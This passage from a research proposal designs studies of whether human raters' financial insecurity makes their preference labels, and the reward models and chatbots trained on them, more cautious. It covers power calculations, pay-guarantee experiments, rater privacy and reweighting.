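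The study would use some answer pairs to check label quality. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in later sessions, rewording them and randomising the order of the answers. They examined three pairs of PluriHarms requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart on the 100-point scale. The study would also include pairs of equally cautious answers, one with an obvious mistake, to test whether money worries affect raters' attention.

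Each rater would get a random selection of pairs, because differences in the pairs raters see can be mistaken for differences in how they judge. Maurer and colleagues describe a dataset in which Hindu raters seemed to judge comments with unusual spellings and slang differently from other raters, but Hindu raters had received more of those comments by coincidence.

### Measuring money and insecurity

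De Courson and colleagues compared household income with unavoidable costs, and researchers could do the same for raters. But in 1.6% of the panel's answers, costs were higher than income, probably more often because of an unusual month than because of extreme poverty. Researchers would therefore also ask raters how many weeks their savings could cover their household's basic needs.

Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, asked Indian labourers whether they could find 1,000 rupees, about four days' wages, in an emergency. About two-thirds said it would be difficult. For a rater on $15 an hour, the equivalent sum would be $480, or four eight-hour days' pay. This question could identify people who own a house or a pension but have no cash.

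To measure pay security, researchers would ask raters how many hours they worked in each of the past eight weeks and how much of their household's income comes from rating. Someone who worked 20 hours every week would have the same average as someone who alternated between 40 hours and none, but much more secure pay. Researchers would also ask raters how likely they thought they were to lose their home or work, and how often money worries distracted them while rating.

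Raters would answer all these questions after labeling, because answering them first could make them think about money while judging the bakery. They would also choose between gambles and sure sums of real money, with stakes worth about a day of each rater's income. Those choices would show whether raters' finances affect their own risk-taking, and whether people who are cautious for themselves are also cautious for the user.

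### From a survey to a pay guarantee

Each stage of the study would rule out explanations that an easier stage leaves open.

| Design | What it would rule out | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of existing raters | Differences in age, schooling and other recorded traits | Whether insecurity makes people cautious or cautious people end up in different jobs |
| The same raters before and after payday | Lasting traits, such as upbringing | The effect of not knowing whether more work will come |
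| A pay guarantee for randomly chosen raters | Differences between the groups before the study, apart from chance | Whether any effect reaches a model |
| Separate reward models for secure and insecure raters, compared with random splits | Gaps that any two sets of raters would produce | Whether the gap changes a chatbot's answers |
| Full training and tests of behaviour | An effect that disappears in the last stage of training | Whether a company's other training would remove it |

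A survey would be the cheapest way to start, but the analysis would have to account for each rater's personal habits. When Maurer and colleagues analyzed POPQUORN this way, they could not confirm the effects of raters' traits that an earlier analysis had reported. They also divided the D3CODE raters at random into two similar halves, and only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. Researchers should therefore look for patterns in one half of their raters and test them in the other.

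For the payday stage, researchers could randomise when raters get their money. Kaur and colleagues hired 408 men to make leaf plates for two weeks. Four days before the end, some received what they had earned so far, while the others received everything on the last day. The rate per plate was the same, and everyone knew the schedule. The men paid early were 40 percentage points more likely to repay a loan in the next three days, and their output rose by about 7%. Breza et al. (2017) similarly varied the timing of a bonus worth 10–15% of a month's salary, which workers received either on payday or about a week before it.

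Kaur and colleagues found a clear reduction in mistakes only among the poorer men, but raters might also read more carefully after being paid. The pairs with an obvious mistake would help to distinguish more careful reading from a change in attitude to risk.

The pay guarantee is the most important part of the study because it would directly change raters' economic security. Researchers would guarantee some randomly chosen raters 20 hours' pay a week for 12 weeks and make up any shortfall. If a project pays $20 an hour and typically offers 12 hours of work a week, the guarantee would cost about $160 a week for each rater, or $1,920 over the 12 weeks.

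A guarantee raises income as well as making it steadier, so a third group would get an extra $160 a week regardless of hours worked. Their average income would rise by about as much as the guaranteed group's, but it would vary as much as before. If the guarantee changed raters' labels and the fixed payment did not, steadier pay would be a likelier cause than higher pay.

Every group would have the same hourly rate, quality checks and bonuses, because otherwise the guarantee could weaken the incentives for careful work that Liu and colleagues analyse. Researchers would also tell a random half of each group that a reviewer would check their labels and that rejections would reduce a small bonus. If the guarantee made raters bolder only when they expected a check, fear of the reviewer would explain this better than a change in their attitude to risk.

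Kaur and colleagues found that output changed when the early payments arrived, but not when they announced them. Researchers should therefore collect labels after announcing the guarantee and again after the first payment. An effect that appeared only after the payment would suggest that raters needed money in hand or had not trusted the promise.

### How many raters the study needs

Suppose the true rates are 50% in one group and 53% in the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

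n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

independent labels. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice that people make about half the time.

Labels from the same person are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1 and each rater labels 50 pairs, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so each group needs about 25,700 labels, or 515 raters. The table shows how these figures change with the number of pairs per rater.

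| Pairs per rater | Raters per group | Labels per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,360 | 4,360 |
| 10 | 830 | 8,300 |
| 50 | 515 | 25,700 |
| 200 | 456 | 91,100 |

Increasing the number of pairs each person labels from 50 to 200 reduces the number of raters needed by only about 60 but adds more than 65,000 labels. Each group needs at least 436 raters, however many pairs each person labels. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found a similar pattern in simulated studies of text summaries. With the number of judgments fixed, the chance of detecting a difference dropped sharply when only a few people made them.

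A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, lasting differences between raters made up 29.1% of the random variation in scores. At a correlation of 0.3, each group would need about 1,370 raters. Some of the variation in emoji scores probably came from people who scored everything high or low. A choice between two answers prevents this, so the correlation in this study could be lower than 0.3.

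These numbers are for one kind of pair. If raters labelled 12 pairs of each of the four kinds, testing each kind separately would require about 760 raters per group, and more after correcting for running four tests. The pay guarantee alone would cost nearly $1 million for 515 raters.

Comparing each rater's choices before and after payday requires far fewer raters than comparing different people, because each person's usual attitude to risk cancels out. If everyone shifted by three points, about 160 raters would be enough, each labelling 25 pairs before payday and 25 after. If the shifts varied from person to person with a standard deviation of ten points, the study would need about 245 raters.

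*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the size of an effect, and warns that comparisons are often inconclusive because there was too little data, rather than because there was no difference. A pilot of that size is far too small to detect a three-point shift, since chance alone typically moves the result of 100 judgments by five points. A somewhat larger pilot could still show which pairs divide raters evenly and how similar each person's labels are to one another.

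### Why a straight line could miss the effect

Many studies test whether caution rises or falls steadily with income. Such a test can completely miss the V-shape that the desperation threshold predicts, as in this invented example with five equal groups of raters.

| Resources | Choose the cautious answer |
|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 47% |
| Second fifth | 56% |
| Middle fifth | 53% |
| Fourth fifth | 50% |
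| Richest fifth | 50% |

The best-fitting straight line through these figures is exactly flat, so a researcher who relied on it would report no effect, even though the two poorest groups differ by nine points.

Researchers should therefore decide in advance to compare people who can't cover their needs, people who only just can and people who are comfortable. They should also test whether labels vary more among poorer raters. Ordinary recruitment might not provide enough people in the worst financial trouble. In the French and British panel, 3.9% of answers fell below the turning point that de Courson and colleagues chose, although a turning point with 11% below it fitted almost as well. Those shares of 515 raters would be 20 and 57 people. With 20, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points between them and everyone else, and with 57, a gap of about seven, so it would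 need to recruit extra raters who are short of money.

### From labels to trained models

If the labels differed, researchers would train one reward model on the insecure raters' labels and another on the secure raters'. Both would start from the same language model and use the same pairs and the same number of labels.

Random splits of the raters would show how large a gap chance alone produces. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) shuffled raters among groups while keeping the groups' relative sizes, then trained models on the shuffled groups for comparison. Researchers studying raters' finances could do the same 19 times. If money had no effect, the gap between the real groups would be the largest of the 20 gaps only one time in 20. Each rater's labels would have to stay together, because dividing them between the groups would make the groups too similar.

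*Whose Preferences?* (2024) adds two checks. It compares models trained on each demographic group's labels with one trained on everybody's, and it repeats the training with different random seeds, which vary the random choices in training. Researchers could also vary the share of labels that come from economically insecure raters, using none, a quarter, half, three-quarters and all. If those raters caused the gap in risk attitudes, it should grow with their share.

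Accuracy is a poor test of the result because it can stay the same when raters' preferences shift. If the share of raters who prefer a warning rises from 60% to 63%, the majority still prefers it, so a model that predicts the majority's choice looks just as accurate. In simulations from *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an unbalanced group of raters made a model's probabilities less accurate but had little effect on how often it chose the right label. Researchers should therefore compare the probabilities that the reward models assign to cautious answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that testing a reward model on more labels from the same raters can't reveal their shared bias, because the test labels contain it too.

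In the last stage, researchers would train chatbots with each reward model at several strengths of the KL penalty, and train others with DPO. The chatbots would then choose between gambles and advise users, and the researchers would count warnings, refusals and hedges separately.

The test questions would have to be new. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It used 200 questions to fit the reward, another 1,000 to train the chatbot, and 200 more to test it, plus 200 test questions of kinds left out of the training. A study of caution could train a chatbot on savings advice, then test it on new questions about savings and on questions about medicine or travel.

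### What would count as an answer

Researchers should publish their criteria before collecting data, so that they can't choose a favourable test afterwards. They should also check that their methods could detect an effect, by changing enough labels to create an artificial three-point shift and seeing whether it appears in the reward model and the chatbot. If the artificial shift disappeared, a negative result from the real labels would be only weak evidence that raters' economic circumstances have no effect.

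| Step | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it for the raters tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances change attitudes | The guarantee changes raters' own paid gambles | Secure and insecure raters differ in the survey, but the guarantee has little effect | The results rule out a meaningful change in every resource group |
| Attitudes change labels | The guarantee shifts labels by at least three points, mostly among raters whose own gambles changed | The shift disappears among raters with equal beliefs and attention, or when nobody checks the labels | The results rule out a three-point shift in every resource group |
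| The change survives training | The gap between reward models is larger than in all 19 random splits and grows with the share of insecure raters | The gap appears with only one starting model | The gap is no larger than in typical random splits, but the artificial shift is detectable |
| It shows in the model's behaviour | The chatbots differ in the same direction on new questions and with different random seeds | They differ only on questions close to the training data | They behave alike, but the artificial shift changes their answers |

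Ruling out an effect takes slightly more data than detecting one. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point shift when the true shift is zero, a study needs about 560 raters per group, with 50 labels each. Ruling out a one-point shift would take about 5,000 raters per group. A one-point shift could still matter, because with a weak KL penalty of 0.1 it could raise the share of answers that include a warning from 50% to 60%.

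Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also set thresholds in advance for their proposed audit of chatbots' emotional style, including a difference of more than 0.3 standard deviations. That threshold may be reasonable for a model's answers, but it would be too high for labels, since a rise from 50% to 53% is only 0.06 standard deviations.

### Protecting the raters

A vendor that knew which raters were in debt could offer them less money, because they would find it harder to refuse. The vendor should therefore never see anyone's financial answers, or even know who took part. An independent university could hold the answers and use random codes to link them to the raters' labels. Because raters are bound by confidentiality agreements, they would need written permission to take part.

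Eckman and colleagues note that collecting and releasing facts about raters can raise privacy concerns. Removing names may not be enough to protect raters. Co-workers might easily recognise the only Welsh-speaking lawyer on a project and could then learn about that lawyer's debts from a public dataset. Researchers could reduce this risk by publishing broad income bands, merging small groups and keeping the detailed records in a secure system.

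Nobody should lose money by taking part. Researchers could pay some raters early but should never delay wages that raters already expect. They should say from the start when the guarantee will end, and could offer it to the other groups afterwards. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose experiments that put raters under stress, and say these would need ethical review because they could revive old traumas. Giving people more security is less risky but also needs review.

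The findings could also harm raters. If financially insecure raters gave more cautious labels, the company's easiest response would be to stop hiring them. Researchers could reduce this danger by having the company agree beforehand not to use the results to screen applicants.

### Correcting a shift and what it would cost

A company that found a shift could reweight its labels to set how much influence each group of raters has. Eckman and colleagues tested this with two imaginary groups of equal size in the population. For each post, the less easily offended group supplied six labels and the other group three, so the researchers counted each of those three twice. This corrected the model's probabilities for offensive language. For hate speech, which was rarer, it helped only on the posts that divided people most evenly.

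Reweighting makes the data less informative. If economically insecure raters supply 10% of the labels and the company wants them to have half the influence, each of their labels must count nine times as much as anyone else's. A thousand labels would then be about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also cannot add the views of groups the company never hired. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind such corrections. Every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the sample, and people with the same recorded traits must answer alike in the sample and the population.

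Recording more traits makes that second assumption more plausible but leaves fewer raters in each group. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for reweighting surveys, describes the same problem. Four income bands, three levels of savings, three levels of job security and ten countries make 360 groups, so a thousand raters would average fewer than three per group. The company would also have to collect financial data that raters have good reason to keep private.

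Reweighting to give insecure raters more influence might improve the advice if they choose warnings because they know what losing £20,000 would do to a family, but it would strengthen a distortion if they choose them because they are worried about their own rent.

Better working conditions would address the cause of raters' worry. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that fair pay and support may improve the data as well as raters' lives. In the earlier example, guaranteeing 20 hours' pay when there are only 12 hours of work would raise the wage bill by two-thirds. A vendor could reduce that cost by keeping fewer people on call and giving each of them more hours. But steady pay would not change caution that raters learned in childhood, and caution that came from years of debt might take more than 12 weeks to change.

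The company could instead decide how cautious it wants the model to be and write that into the model's principles or rubrics. For example, a principle could tell the model to state the odds, then advise against any investment that could leave the user unable to pay for six months of basic needs. Under that rule, the model would advise against the bakery if the £20,000 were the user's only savings, but would help plan it if the user had another £200,000. The company would need no data on raters' finances.

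As with a rubric, though, the risk attitude of whoever chose the six months would affect every user. The model might also apply the principle to questions about bakeries but not to questions about surgery. The company would need to test the model on subjects outside its training and check whether labels collected for other purposes, such as helpfulness, were still making it more or less cautious than intended.
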